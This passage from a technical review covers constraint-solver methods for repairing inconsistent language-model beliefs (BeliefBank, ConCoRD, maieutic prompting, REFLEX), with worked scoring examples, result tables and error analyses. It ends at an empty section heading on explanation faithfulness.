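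A better test of consistency would withhold some rules, run the solver on the rest and count how many of the withheld rules the repaired beliefs break. If the repair had moved the beliefs closer to the facts, they should break fewer of those rules than before. Kassner and colleagues scored the solver on the rules it had used, which leaves F1 as the independent test.

F1 is not fully independent of the solver, because the researchers labelled some statements by hand and derived the rest from the same rules that the solver uses. Suppose one rule stated that birds can fly and one of the entities were a penguin. "A penguin can fly" would be labelled true, the solver would push the model's answer towards yes, and the wrong answer would be scored as correct. More generally, if the model gets the hand-labelled statements right and is confident in them, a solver that follows the rules will tend to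 reproduce the remaining labels. Some of the 16.5-point gain therefore measures agreement with the labelling procedure. These results don't show how much, though most of the rules are obvious enough ("if X is a dog, X has a tail") that the large majority of the labels should be right. The 8.5-point gain from random feedback is less affected, because that version doesn't use the rules to choose reminders, although the researchers scored it against the same labels.

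The larger limitation is that people had to supply the rules. The dataset covers simple statements about animals and plants, and the researchers selected its implications by hand. Contradictions in ordinary use take other forms. Kassner and colleagues report a real exchange in which a model answers that oxygen is colourless, then that it is blue, then that plants produce oxygen, and finally that the gas plants produce is green. To detect these contradictions, a system has to turn open answers into statements and recognise that "the gas plants produce" is oxygen. Kassner and colleagues suggest using a classifier trained to recognise entailment between sentences, which could identify when a stored answer meets the condition of a rule. Another possibility is to ask the model for the rules, with questions such as "Do dogs have tails?". That would remove the manual work, but the rules would contain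 the model's mistakes.

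## Estimating entailment and contradiction with an inference model

In 2022 Mitchell and colleagues replaced BeliefBank's hand-written rules with estimated ones in ConCoRD (Consistency Correction through Relation Detection). ConCoRD passes pairs of the base model's own answers to a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that takes two sentences in order and outputs the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Such classifiers are trained on large collections of human-labelled sentence pairs. For this step, ConCoRD used versions of RoBERTa and ALBERT, two language models from 2019.

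### From questions to a graph

ConCoRD works on a batch of related questions, in six steps:

1. The base model proposes one or more candidate answers to each question, each with a probability.
2. A small converter model turns each question and candidate into a statement. "What is the capital of Georgia?" and "Tbilisi" become "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia".
3. The NLI model classifies pairs of statements in both orders. If each statement entails the other, ConCoRD treats them as equivalent.
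4. ConCoRD discards neutral pairs and every relation whose probability is below a threshold λ.
5. It combines the remaining relations and the base model's probabilities in a factor graph.
6. The MaxSAT solver RC2 looks for the combination of answers with the highest score.

Step 2 converts each question and answer into a statement because NLI models learn from declarative sentences and handle a question followed by an answer less well. Mitchell and colleagues trained the converter on about 67,000 examples, including half of BeliefBank's facts, so their claim that ConCoRD needs no training applies only to the base model and the NLI model.

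ConCoRD re-ranks the base model's finished answers without changing how the model generates them, so it can't return an answer that the model did not propose. The answer it selects for a question can also change with the other questions in the batch, because they supply the evidence for or against it.

### Scoring a set of answers

Let p be the base model's probability for a candidate answer and q the NLI model's probability for a relation. The score of a complete set of answers is

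$$\phi = \prod_{\text{chosen answers}} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta} \;\times\; \prod_{\text{broken relations}} (1-q)^{\,1-\beta},$$

and a hard constraint requires exactly one answer per question. A relation that holds contributes a factor of 1. The setting β lies between 0 and 1 and trades the base model against the NLI model. At β = 1 ConCoRD returns the base model's answers unchanged, and at β = 0 it considers only whether the answers fit together. BeliefBank used the letter λ for its version of this trade-off, whereas in ConCoRD λ is the threshold in step 4.

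The MaxSAT solver uses the negative logarithm of each factor as a penalty. Ignoring β, violating a relation with probability 0.95 adds a penalty of 3.0, and violating one with probability 0.6 adds a penalty of 0.9.

For yes/no questions, ConCoRD keeps a single statement per question and lets the solver make it true or false. Here the odds p/(1−p) avoid the distortion in BeliefBank's penalties, because a probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1, which favour neither truth value. With two competing candidates, however, the odds count the model's preference twice. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give odds of 1.22 and 0.82, so the score favours the first candidate by a ratio of 1.49, although the ratio of the probabilities is only 1.22. A lower β can compensate for this.

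Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with two questions, the capital of Afghanistan and the capital of Georgia. The base model's most probable answer to both is Tbilisi. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives Tbilisi 0.55 and Kabul 0.45 for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 0.9 and Atlanta 0.1 for Georgia. The NLI model assigns probability 0.95 to a contradiction between "Tbilisi is the capital of Afghanistan" and "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia". At β = 0.5 every factor is square-rooted, but the table leaves this out because it doesn't affect the ranking.

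| Afghanistan | Georgia | Odds | Factor for the contradiction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.22 × 9 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.82 × 9 | 1 | 7.4 |
| Tbilisi | Atlanta | 1.22 × 0.11 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Kabul | Atlanta | 0.82 × 0.11 | 1 | 0.09 |

Without the contradiction, the solver would choose Tbilisi for both countries, with a product of 11. With it, the solver changes the Afghan answer to Kabul, and would keep Tbilisi for both only if β were above about 0.88. The repair works because the base model is more confident in Tbilisi for Georgia than for Afghanistan. If it had been more confident in the Afghan answer, the same contradiction would have changed the Georgian answer to Atlanta.

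### The entailment correction

The solver can satisfy any number of entailments that share a premise by making that premise false. BeliefBank's backward rules were meant to counter the same problem.

For example, suppose the base model gives "a sparrow is a bird" a probability of 0.8, and the NLI model finds ten statements that follow from it, each with probability 0.9. The base model accepts eight of the ten and wrongly rejects two. If we ignore β and hold those ten answers fixed, keeping "a sparrow is a bird" scores 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04, while dropping it scores 1. The correct belief is therefore dropped because of two mistakes. The eight correct answers don't offset them, because an entailment with a true conclusion holds whether or not its condition is true.

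Mitchell and colleagues therefore changed the factor so that an entailment counts for more when both statements are true. By their explanation, the factor is 1 if both are true, √(1−q) if the condition is false, and 1−q if the condition is true and the conclusion is false. Dropping the sparrow belief now multiplies the score by (√0.1)^10 = 0.00001, so the solver keeps the belief. With n entailments of equal probability and k false conclusions, the links multiply the score by (1−q)^k if the solver keeps the condition and by (1−q)^(n/2) if it drops it. The links therefore support the condition when fewer than half of its conclusions are false, which amounts to a majority vote.

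That vote isn't logically justified. "A bat is a bird" entails that a bat has wings, can fly, is an animal and needs food. All four are true, so under the correction they all count in favour of the false belief. BeliefBank's backward rules carry the same risk, as in the earlier example of a rat judged to be a cat.

The correction still helped in most tests. On BeliefBank it raised F1 from 0.909 to 0.914 for Macaw-large and from 0.886 to 0.931 for Macaw-3B. The larger model's raw F1 was 0.855, so the correction accounts for more than half of its total gain. The correction helped in five of the six combinations of base model and NLI model, although Mitchell and colleagues write that it "consistently improves" performance. The exception was the image model ViLT with one version of RoBERTa, where accuracy was 0.804 with the correction and 0.810 without it.

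### Results on BeliefBank

The main test used BeliefBank's questions, and Mitchell and colleagues tuned β and λ on its calibration facts. They also ran the solver on BeliefBank's own rules (the "gold rules" below) instead of estimated ones.

| Model | Measure | Raw answers | Gold rules | ConCoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-large | F1 | 0.831 | 0.862 | 0.914 |
| Macaw-large | Consistency | 0.835 | 0.934 | 0.920 |
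| Macaw-3B | F1 | 0.855 | 0.905 | 0.931 |
| Macaw-3B | Consistency | 0.871 | 0.936 | 0.947 |

The rise in consistency is better evidence for ConCoRD than it was for BeliefBank, because ConCoRD's solver had no access to the rules used to score it. The F1 score is partly circular for both.

ConCoRD's final F1 of 0.914 can't be fairly compared with the 0.866 of BeliefBank's combined system, because that system started from a raw F1 of only 0.693. The gold-rules run is a fairer comparison, since it starts from the same raw answers as ConCoRD.

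The estimated rules beat the given ones on F1 for both models. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better than following a fixed list. One possible reason is that a written rule such as "if X is a bird, X can fly" applies to penguins as well as sparrows. The NLI model's input includes the animal's name, so it can predict no relation between "a penguin is a bird" and "a penguin can fly". Another possible reason is that the NLI model is applied to all the statements about an animal and finds many relations that no written rule covers, which gives the solver more evidence about each answer.

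A weak baseline may explain some of the gap. For Macaw-3B, the solver given the scoring rules ended with lower consistency (0.936) than the solver without them (0.947). A solver working directly on those rules could have satisfied nearly all of them, as BeliefBank's did with 96% or more. The gold-rules run therefore left many of its own rules broken, which suggests that its weights or settings contributed to the gap, as well as the quality of the rules. The result supports the claim that estimated rules can replace written ones on this dataset, but it is weaker support for the claim that they are better.

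ConCoRD changed 1,000 of Macaw-3B's answers, about 8% of the total. Of these, 723 changes corrected a mistake and 277 introduced one.

### Questions about images

BeliefBank's statements come from templates, which makes them easy for the NLI model to classify. Mitchell and colleagues also tried ConCoRD on ConVQA, a set of images with groups of related questions such as "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?". For each question, ConCoRD used the base model's two most likely answers as candidates. On 6,751 test questions about 725 images, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 70.6% for the model LXMERT and from 78.4% to 80.4% for ViLT.

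LXMERT had the right answer among its top two 82.4% of the time, so ConCoRD achieved only about 30% of the possible improvement. With ViLT it achieved about 20%. As on BeliefBank, close to 30% of the changes were for the worse (238 of 814 with LXMERT).

The paper also reports "perfect consistency", the share of question groups with every answer correct, which rose from 36.0% to 40.9% for LXMERT and from 48.9% to 54.8% for ViLT. This is a strict form of accuracy, since a group of wrong answers does not count towards it even if they agree with one another.

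Mitchell and colleagues show several failures, most of which arose before the solver ran. In one, the right answer ("sheet") was not among the two candidates. In another, the converter garbled the statement, so the NLI model missed the relevant relation. The dataset also counted "sky" as wrong because its reference answer was "in sky". In the remaining case, the base model was so confident in a wrong answer that the solver changed a correct answer to make the two consistent.

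### What the gains depend on

To find out which relations mattered, Mitchell and colleagues removed either the entailments or the contradictions and tuned the settings again. Macaw-large did better with contradictions alone (F1 of 0.892) than with entailments alone (0.827), which left it slightly below its raw score of 0.831. Macaw-3B did better with entailments alone (0.917) than with contradictions alone (0.865), and entailments alone gave it most of the gain it got from using both. On the image questions, either kind alone did nearly as well as both together, which suggests that the two often carry the same information.

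The choice of NLI model made a comparable difference. With Macaw-3B, three NLI models gave F1 scores of 0.892, 0.918 and 0.931 on BeliefBank, a spread of about half the total gain. The model that scored lowest on BeliefBank also scored lowest on images but highest on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. Mitchell and colleagues could not identify what makes an NLI model suit a task, so anyone who uses the method on a new subject needs labelled examples to choose one.

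The trade-off β mattered more than the threshold λ. In the tuning runs with ViLT, almost every λ had a β that worked well, but some values of β worked badly at every λ. The best settings varied widely. For Macaw-3B on BeliefBank, β was 0.804, so a contradiction with probability 0.95 overturns a yes/no answer only if the base model's confidence in it is below about 0.68. Overturning an answer with confidence 0.9 takes four such contradictions. For LXMERT on images, β was 0.208, so one such contradiction can overturn an answer that the base model prefers by 0.99 to 0.01. Some of that difference comes from the double counting of odds when there are two candidates, but the low β also means that LXMERT's own confidence did little except break ties.

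### How often the relations are wrong

These experiments score the repaired answers, so they don't measure how often the NLI model was wrong. Later work does, and the error rates depend heavily on the subject. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) notes that models trained on a collection of sentence pairs generally reach human accuracy on new pairs of the same kind, but their accuracy drops on pairs of a different kind.

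*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) found an extreme difference in an NLI model's accuracy between two datasets. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the model reached an accuracy of 0.743, about the same as three large language models (0.70 to 0.78). On CliniFact, a set of clinical claims, it reached 0.270, while the language models reached 0.79 to 0.84. It labelled 697 of the 1,587 clinical claims as contradicted by the evidence, although none of them was.

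Much of that failure came from how the system used the classifier's output. For most of the claims that the system should have marked as lacking evidence, the NLI model put over 90% of its probability on "neutral", but the system compared only the small probabilities left for entailment and contradiction. ConCoRD avoids this error by keeping a relation only if it is the most likely label and its probability exceeds λ. The threshold doesn't remove errors that the classifier makes with high confidence.

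In *FactReasoner*, Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) compared an NLI classifier with a large language model inside the same factor graph. To check a long text against outside sources, their system splits it into single claims, retrieves passages for each and estimates which passages entail or contradict which claims. They tested it on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Each had about 31 claims, and human annotators had judged about 20 of them to be supported.

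| Relation judge | Supported claims per biography | Contradicted claims per biography | F1, own passages only | F1, all passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT classifier | 10 | 16 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The counts of supported and contradicted claims are for the version that compares every claim with every passage. The last two columns matter most for ConCoRD. The two judges performed about equally well when the graph linked each claim only to the passages retrieved for it. Comparing each claim with all the passages helped the language model, because a passage retrieved for one claim often shows whether another is true. It hurt the classifier, probably because the classifier finds false contradictions between unrelated texts and so makes more errors when it compares more pairs. ConCoRD also compares statements across the whole batch, which helps to explain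 why its best threshold on BeliefBank was as high as 0.86 or 0.87.

FactReasoner also computes a probability for each claim, whereas a MaxSAT solver returns only the single best assignment. If one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9, the claim's probability of being true is 0.32. Adding a passage that contradicts the second raises it to 0.59. Spurious entailments remained, though, even with language models as judges. On history forum questions with no reference labels, the system accepted slightly more claims than DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model working alone, which Marinescu and colleagues attribute to false links between passages and claims.

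Language models also make errors as judges. In a pilot for *Privacy Washing* (2026), a study of contradictions within companies' privacy policies, an NLI model flagged 71 pairs of passages. A human reviewer judged 45 of them genuine contradictions, 19 borderline and 7 false. A panel of language models confirmed 126 pairs, but the NLI model had scored 112 of these below its threshold, many at exactly zero. The two methods agreed on only 14 pairs, so the panel missed at least 31 of the 45 contradictions the reviewer accepted. The panel read commitments too literally, explained away practices that broke them, or relied on distinctions that the policies didn't make. The pilot had one reviewer and used an early version of the system, so its exact rates deserve little weight. Still, neither judge looks like a safe substitute for human labels.

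Small language models can do well in a narrow field. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, classified 92.18% of pairs correctly on MathNLI, a test of inference between mathematical statements. The version without instruction training scored 83.30%. On steps taken from real solutions, with GPT-4.1's verdicts as the reference, most of its errors were wrong verdicts of "neutral". In a constraint graph, missing a link this way leaves existing errors in place, which is less harmful than inventing a link that can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

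A single error rate also does not show how well a judge does on pairs that people label differently. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) chose its judge, Gemma-4-31B-it, from 13 language models by testing them only on pairs where at least 80% of human annotators gave the same label. This is a reasonable way to pick a judge, but accuracy on such pairs overstates accuracy on ordinary ones.

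### When the solver adds nothing

Solving over accurate relations doesn't always improve the result. *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* (Feng and Bikakis, 2026) studies enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated part. For example, "The weather report predicts rain, so take an umbrella" leaves out the link between rain and umbrellas. Given two candidates for the missing part, the system translates each sentence into a logical formula and uses an NLI model to link pieces of the formulas. It then turns those links into weighted MaxSAT clauses and selects the candidate that creates less conflict and has more support.

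Asking the same NLI model directly which candidate fitted better was more accurate on all five test sets, with 57.75% to 80% correct against 49.55% to 73.5% for the better of the two solver-based versions. Much of the loss probably comes from the translation into logic, which leaves the NLI model comparing fragments like "dog chase cat" instead of sentences. ConCoRD keeps whole sentences, and its solver combines evidence from many questions that the NLI model never processes together. The comparison is still a useful check, because any benefit from a solver has to come from combining evidence in this way. Feng and Bikakis value their logical version mainly because it shows which links and formulas led to each choice.

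Their two versions also handle uncertain relations differently. The simpler one uses only the most confident link for each piece of the target formula. The better one treats every candidate link, and the option of no link, as equally likely, samples 100 combinations and averages the results. This raised accuracy by 3 to 31 points, although the largest gain came mostly from breaking ties. Removing the "no link" option lowered accuracy on all five test sets. The better version took about 84 times as long to solve as the simpler one, which took between 1 and 2 milliseconds per example.

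### The cost of comparing every pair

ConCoRD's solver takes under 4 milliseconds per BeliefBank question on average, but comparing the statements takes more compute. BeliefBank has about 149 statements for each of 85 animals and plants, which makes about 22,000 ordered pairs for each one and nearly two million in total. A small classifier can handle that many, but using a large language model as the judge takes much more compute. For a biography with 31 claims and three passages per claim, FactReasoner's all-passages version can need nearly 2,900 prompts, while simpler checkers need 31. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* lists the option of comparing each claim only with its nearest neighbours. The number of comparisons then grows in proportion to the number of claims instead of its square, but this method misses conflicts between claims that don't resemble each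 other.

Another way to reduce computation is to ask a language model for the whole graph in one prompt. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, tested this on made-up statements with known relations. For example, "the living room is hot" conflicts with "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold". The model had to label each pair as consistent, inconsistent or unrelated, and models trained for long reasoning, such as o1-mini, gave promising results. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) applies the idea to transcripts and reports. Its method prompts the model for the graph several times and takes the median of the answers, because they vary between attempts.

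These graphs record only how well statements fit together, and the solver divides the statements into an accepted and a rejected group so that most conflicts fall between the groups. Huntsman and Thomas illustrate this with statements about Dutch cities. All the best divisions accept that The Hague is the capital, because the parliament and the prime minister are there. A division that correctly names Amsterdam scores slightly lower. They note that direct observations or firm earlier conclusions can enter the calculation as extra weighted clauses, as the base model's odds do in ConCoRD.

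## Letting the model write out its own reasons

ConCoRD compares answers that the base model has already given, so the solver has almost nothing to compare when a question is asked on its own. To give the solver more to compare, two systems from 2022 and 2023 ask the model for reasons, and then for reasons behind those reasons, and add each one to the constraint graph as a statement. In principle, the model also generates the rules.

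### Maieutic prompting

The word "maieutic" comes from the Greek for midwifery, which Socrates used as an image for drawing out ideas through questions. Maieutic prompting decides whether a claim is true. Jung, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, ran it on an early version of GPT-3, with six worked examples in the prompt and no training. It has five steps:

1. The model explains why the claim would be true and why it would be false, whatever it would answer if asked directly. For "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars", one explanation is "False, because Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek".
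2. The system asks the model about each explanation and about its negation. Jung and colleagues call an explanation logically integral if the model accepts one of the two and rejects the other.
3. A branch stops at a logically integral explanation. If an explanation fails the test, the system treats it as a new claim and asks why it would be true and why it would be false.
4. At the maximum depth, the system prunes every branch that still ends in an explanation that fails the test.
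5. The system turns the remaining tree into weighted clauses, and a MaxSAT solver picks the truth values that satisfy the most weight.

The test in step 2 guards against models that label almost any statement as true, like the one that did so for both the claim that an albatross is an organism and its negation.

Each statement E at the end of a branch gets a belief weight, which compares how readily the model calls E true with how readily it calls the negation true:

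$$w_E = \frac{p(\text{true} \mid E) - p(\text{true} \mid \neg E)}{p(\text{true} \mid E) + p(\text{true} \mid \neg E)}.$$

If the model gives "Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek" a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.1, the weight is 0.8. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.8, the weight is only 0.06, and the statement fails the integrity test because the model accepts both. The weight is negative for a statement the model rejects, so the penalty for overturning a rejection has to be the weight's absolute value.

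A relation weight measures how well an explanation fits the answer it was written for:

$$w_{E,Q,A} = \frac{p(E \mid Q, A)}{p(E \mid Q, A) + p(E \mid Q, \neg A)},$$

where Q is the claim and A is the answer, true or false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model also writes "Captain Kirk travels through space" as a reason for answering true, and that both explanations have a belief weight of 0.8. The Star Trek explanation is four times as likely after "false" as after "true", so its relation weight is 0.8. The space-travel explanation is equally likely after either answer, so its relation weight is 0.5. Accepting the claim carries a penalty of at least 0.8, and rejecting it carries a penalty of 0.5, so the solver rejects it.

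The space-travel explanation is no evidence for either answer, but it still adds 0.5 in favour of the answer it was written for. Enough irrelevant explanations could therefore outweigh a good one. Only statements at the ends of branches have belief weights, so the model's direct answer to the claim has no weight and the verdict depends entirely on the explanations.

These relation weights connect an explanation only to the claim directly above it. To compare statements across branches, Jung and colleagues ran an NLI classifier (RoBERTa) on every pair of statements in the tree. Each entailment or contradiction it finds becomes a clause with a weight of 1, which worked better than using the classifier's probabilities. Belief weights can't exceed 1, so each of these clauses counts at least as much as any single belief. The best version of maieutic prompting gets its statements from GPT-3 and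 its rules from a classifier, much as ConCoRD does.

### What maieutic prompting achieved

Jung and colleagues used three benchmarks with yes/no answers. Com2Sense and CSQA 2.0 test common sense, and CREAK tests claims about particular people, places and things. They compared maieutic prompting with four other ways of prompting the same model:

- Standard prompting asks for the answer straight away.
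- Chain of thought asks the model to reason before it answers.
- Self-consistency samples 20 chains of thought and takes the most common answer.
- Generated knowledge prompting has the model write 20 pieces of relevant knowledge and combines the answers they lead to.

A maieutic tree has at most 18 explanations, so the last two methods could use slightly more generated text. Except for the last column, the table gives accuracy in percent on the development sets. The T5 model is included for comparison and was trained on labelled examples.

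| Method | Com2Sense | CSQA 2.0 | CREAK | CREAK contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 58.1 | 54.1 | 60.3 | 55.2 |
| Chain of thought | 61.6 | 59.6 | 64.8 | 59.4 |
| Self-consistency | 61.4 | 60.8 | 70.5 | 64.8 |
| Generated knowledge prompting | 61.8 | 59.7 | 75.4 | 68.2 |
| Maieutic prompting | 72.5 | 69.5 | 85.2 | 77.4 |
| T5-11B, supervised | 77.2 | 68.5 | 89.5 | 75.2 |

Maieutic prompting beat the next-best prompting method by 9 to 11 points on each development set. Jung and colleagues tuned their settings on those sets, but the method's scores on the separate test sets were similar (75.0, 68.3 and 85.3), so overfitting doesn't explain the lead. In their abstract, they claim an improvement of "up to 20%" over other prompting methods, which matches the gap to chain of thought on CREAK. Generated knowledge prompting also beat chain of thought on CREAK, by 10 points.

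They also claim that the lead widens substantially on pairs of similar questions with opposite answers, such as "Barack Obama has daughters" and "Barack Obama has no daughter", which make up the CREAK contrast set. The claim holds against the supervised models, since T5-11B is 4.3 points ahead on the CREAK development set and 2.2 points behind on the contrast set. It doesn't hold against the other prompting methods, since the lead over generated knowledge prompting shrinks from 9.8 points on the development set to 9.2 on the contrast set, and the lead over chain of thought shrinks from 20.4 to 18.0.

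The full method's accuracy on Com2Sense was 72.5%. It fell to 68.4% when GPT-3 wrote explanations without being given an answer to explain, and to 65.6% when the relation weights came from GPT-3 instead of the classifier. The version with GPT-3's weights still beat the best other prompting method by about four points, and the classifier added another seven.

Adding a second level of explanations also raised accuracy, from 61.3%, about the same as chain of thought, to 72.5%. A third level didn't help (72.4%), and neither did sampling more than three explanations per answer at the first level. Jung and colleagues think deeper explanations drift off topic and extra ones repeat the others.

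Six experts in language processing also rated the explanations that the solver had accepted for 100 CSQA 2.0 questions, half of them answered wrongly. Of the wrongly answered questions, 42% had entirely factual explanations, and 23% had explanations that would have fully helped someone reach the right answer. Jung and colleagues found that many of these questions had no clear-cut answer. For the other 58% of the wrongly answered questions, the solver had accepted at least one statement that was not factual, even though the set had passed the consistency calculation.

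### REFLEX, step by step

A maieutic tree evaluates one yes/no claim, and each explanation has to support or undermine the statement above it on its own. Kassner and colleagues (2023) designed REFLEX for multiple-choice questions and for reasons that work only in combination. Its base model, Entailer (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022), is a version of the 11-billion-parameter language model T5 trained to answer questions, to write premises that would entail a given statement, and to judge whether premises entail it.

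REFLEX builds its graph as follows:

1. It turns each answer option into a statement, called a hypothesis.
2. It asks the model whether the hypothesis is true and records the label and the confidence.
3. A small separate model writes the negation of the hypothesis, and REFLEX asks about that as well. A rule that exactly one of the two is true (an XOR rule) joins them.
4. It asks the model for premises that would together entail the hypothesis.
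5. It asks the model whether those premises do entail the hypothesis. The confidence in that answer becomes the weight of the rule.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 for every premise and every negation, down to a depth of five.
7. It adds the constraint over the answer options and passes the whole graph to the MaxSAT solver.

After the solver chooses the labels, REFLEX deletes any rules those labels violate, and the rest of the graph serves as the explanation for the answer.

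REFLEX rescales the confidences before solving because the raw scores cluster near 0 and 1. A raw confidence c becomes a penalty of e^(9(c−1)) for flipping a statement, or 1.02 × e^(36(c−1)) for breaking an entailment rule. The penalty for flipping a belief is 0.84 if it is held at 0.98 and 0.03 if it is held at 0.6. This mostly removes the distortion that BeliefBank's penalties had for undecided answers. An entailment rule has little effect unless its confidence is close to 1, since the penalty for breaking it is 0.71 at 0.99 and 0.03 at 0.9. Each half of an XOR rule has a fixed penalty of 1.1.

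Kassner and colleagues illustrate the process with this question: does heating ice (A) change its chemical make-up, (B) leave a puddle, or (C) make it even colder? When REFLEX queried the model directly about whether heating ice will leave a puddle, the model answered no. REFLEX then prompted it for premises that would entail the puddle, and it generated "heating ice will cause the ice to melt" and "melting ice will result in a puddle". The model accepted both premises and accepted that together they entail the puddle. It also rejected the negation, "heating ice will not leave a puddle".

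The paper doesn't give the confidences for this example, so the ones below are invented, but the penalties follow the paper's formulas. Suppose the model labels the puddle statement false with confidence 0.6 and its negation false with 0.98. It labels as true the statements that heating melts the ice (0.98) and that melting results in a puddle (0.97), as well as the rule (0.99). The example omits the other answer options.

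| Repair | Flipped labels | Broken entailment | Broken XOR rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 0.71 | 1.10 | 1.81 |
| Accept "will leave a puddle" | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Accept "will not leave a puddle" | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.55 |
| Reject "melting ice will result in a puddle" | 0.76 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.86 |

The solver accepts the statement about the puddle, and REFLEX gives the right answer, B. With these numbers, the premises and the negation support the same conclusion, and the model's confidence in its original answer is low enough that correcting it adds almost no penalty.

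REFLEX ignores an XOR rule if the scores of a statement and its negation are within 0.3 of each other, because Kassner and colleagues treat a small difference as a sign of uncertainty. Taken literally, this condition also removes the rule when the model affirms both sides with equal confidence, which is the clearest kind of contradiction.

### What REFLEX changes

Maieutic prompting doesn't require the model to confirm that its explanation supports the answer. The relation weight only measures how likely the model is to write the explanation after that answer. REFLEX queries the model about each rule and gives the rule weight only if the model accepts it. But the model can accept a wrong rule. In another of the paper's examples, the model supported "spiders give live birth" with the premises that rodents give live birth and that a spider is a rodent.

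REFLEX also allows joint premises, which entail a conclusion only together. For example, "Heating ice will cause the ice to melt" doesn't entail that a puddle forms unless melting ice results in a puddle. With both premises in a single rule, the solver can resolve a conflict by giving up either premise, the conclusion or the rule. For one question, a bad rule from the model conflicted with several of its beliefs, and the solver gave up the rule and kept the beliefs.

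The third change is that REFLEX solves for all answer options at once. When asked separately whether giraffes and spiders give live birth, the model answered yes to both and was more confident about spiders. In a single graph, the constraint that at most one option should be true makes evidence for giraffes count against spiders. The model had also accepted that spiders don't give live birth, and the solver rejected the spider option.

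REFLEX also keeps the model's direct answer to each hypothesis as a weighted belief, which maieutic prompting leaves out. Its graphs are much larger, averaging over 350 statements per question, compared with at most 18 explanations in maieutic prompting.

### Results on three question sets

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on EntailmentBank, OBQA and QuaRTz, three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about school science. They left the weights of the T5 model unchanged and tuned REFLEX's settings once, on EntailmentBank's development questions. The table gives percentages for the test questions.

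| Question set | Questions | Consistency, base model | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, base model | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, but, as with BeliefBank, the score uses the solver's own rules. Accuracy barely changed, with about two more correct answers on EntailmentBank, five more on OBQA and two fewer on QuaRTz. On the EntailmentBank development questions, which Kassner and colleagues had used for tuning, accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.8%, but most of that gain disappeared on the test questions.

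BeliefBank's solver raised F1 by 16.5 points, but accuracy stayed flat in REFLEX. One likely reason is that REFLEX's rules come from the same model as the beliefs, while BeliefBank's rules were mostly true because people had checked them. If the model wrongly believes that spiders are rodents, the rules built on that belief push the solver towards the wrong answer. The baseline was also harder to improve because it always picks the single option with the highest confidence, even if the model said yes to two.

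Kassner and colleagues tested which rules mattered by withholding one type at a time from the solver and then scoring consistency on the full set of rules. They used the EntailmentBank development questions, where the base model's consistency was 87.5%.

| Rules given to the solver | Consistency |
|---|---|
| All | 96.1 |
| All except the constraint over the options | 95.8 |
| All except the entailment rules | 93.8 |
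| All except the XOR rules | 90.4 |

The XOR rules contributed most. Without them, the solver recovered only about a third of the full gain. This suggests that much of the inconsistency REFLEX removes consists of simple cases where the model affirms or denies both a statement and its negation. The experiment comes close to the withheld-rule test that BeliefBank lacked, but its scores combine the withheld rules with the ones the solver had, so it is unclear from the published numbers whether the repaired beliefs broke fewer of the withheld rules.

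Building the graph takes up most of REFLEX's running time. The solver takes less than a millisecond per question, but each call to the model to write or score a statement takes about two seconds, and Kassner and colleagues report that a typical graph has about 600 nodes. A question takes about 10 seconds when all calls at the same depth run in parallel. They estimate that running the calls one after another would take several minutes, though 600 calls of two seconds each would take 20 minutes.

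### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Kassner and colleagues went through 50 randomly chosen EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX had answered wrongly and sorted the causes into five groups.

Missing rules accounted for about 30% of the errors. One question was whether a person cannot survive losing the liver, a lung or a kidney. REFLEX chose a lung, because the graph had no rule that a person with two lungs can survive losing one. Enforcing consistency can't correct this error, since the beliefs in the graph don't conflict with the wrong answer.

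Wrong beliefs accounted for about another 30%. The model correctly denied that river deltas are a type of reservoir that could always provide fresh water. But it also strongly believed that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water. Those beliefs entail the statement it had denied, so the solver flipped a right answer to a wrong one. Two confident beliefs also overruled a less confident one in the puddle repair, where the premises were true, and the solver cannot distinguish the two cases.

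Wrong rules caused about 10% of the errors, often because the model confused "some" with "all". It inferred that spiders catch their prey with trickery from the premises that some animals do and that a spider is an animal. It also reasoned that, since some people don't mind not moving for an hour and breathing is a kind of movement, some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

The last two groups, at about 10% each, are partly due to flaws in the questions. In one, the model read a statement in a valid but unexpected way. For example, it denied that mountain glaciers could always provide fresh water, because the glaciers will not always be there. In the other, more than one option was right. For example, a beach ball can be filled with oxygen or with water, and REFLEX found valid reasons for both, but the answer key accepts only oxygen.

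Kassner and colleagues write that the shares add up to more than 100% because one question can fall into several groups, but the approximate shares they report add up to 90%. They examined only 50 questions, so a 30% share is about 15 questions, and the order of the smaller groups could easily change with another sample.

### Whether the explanation is faithful

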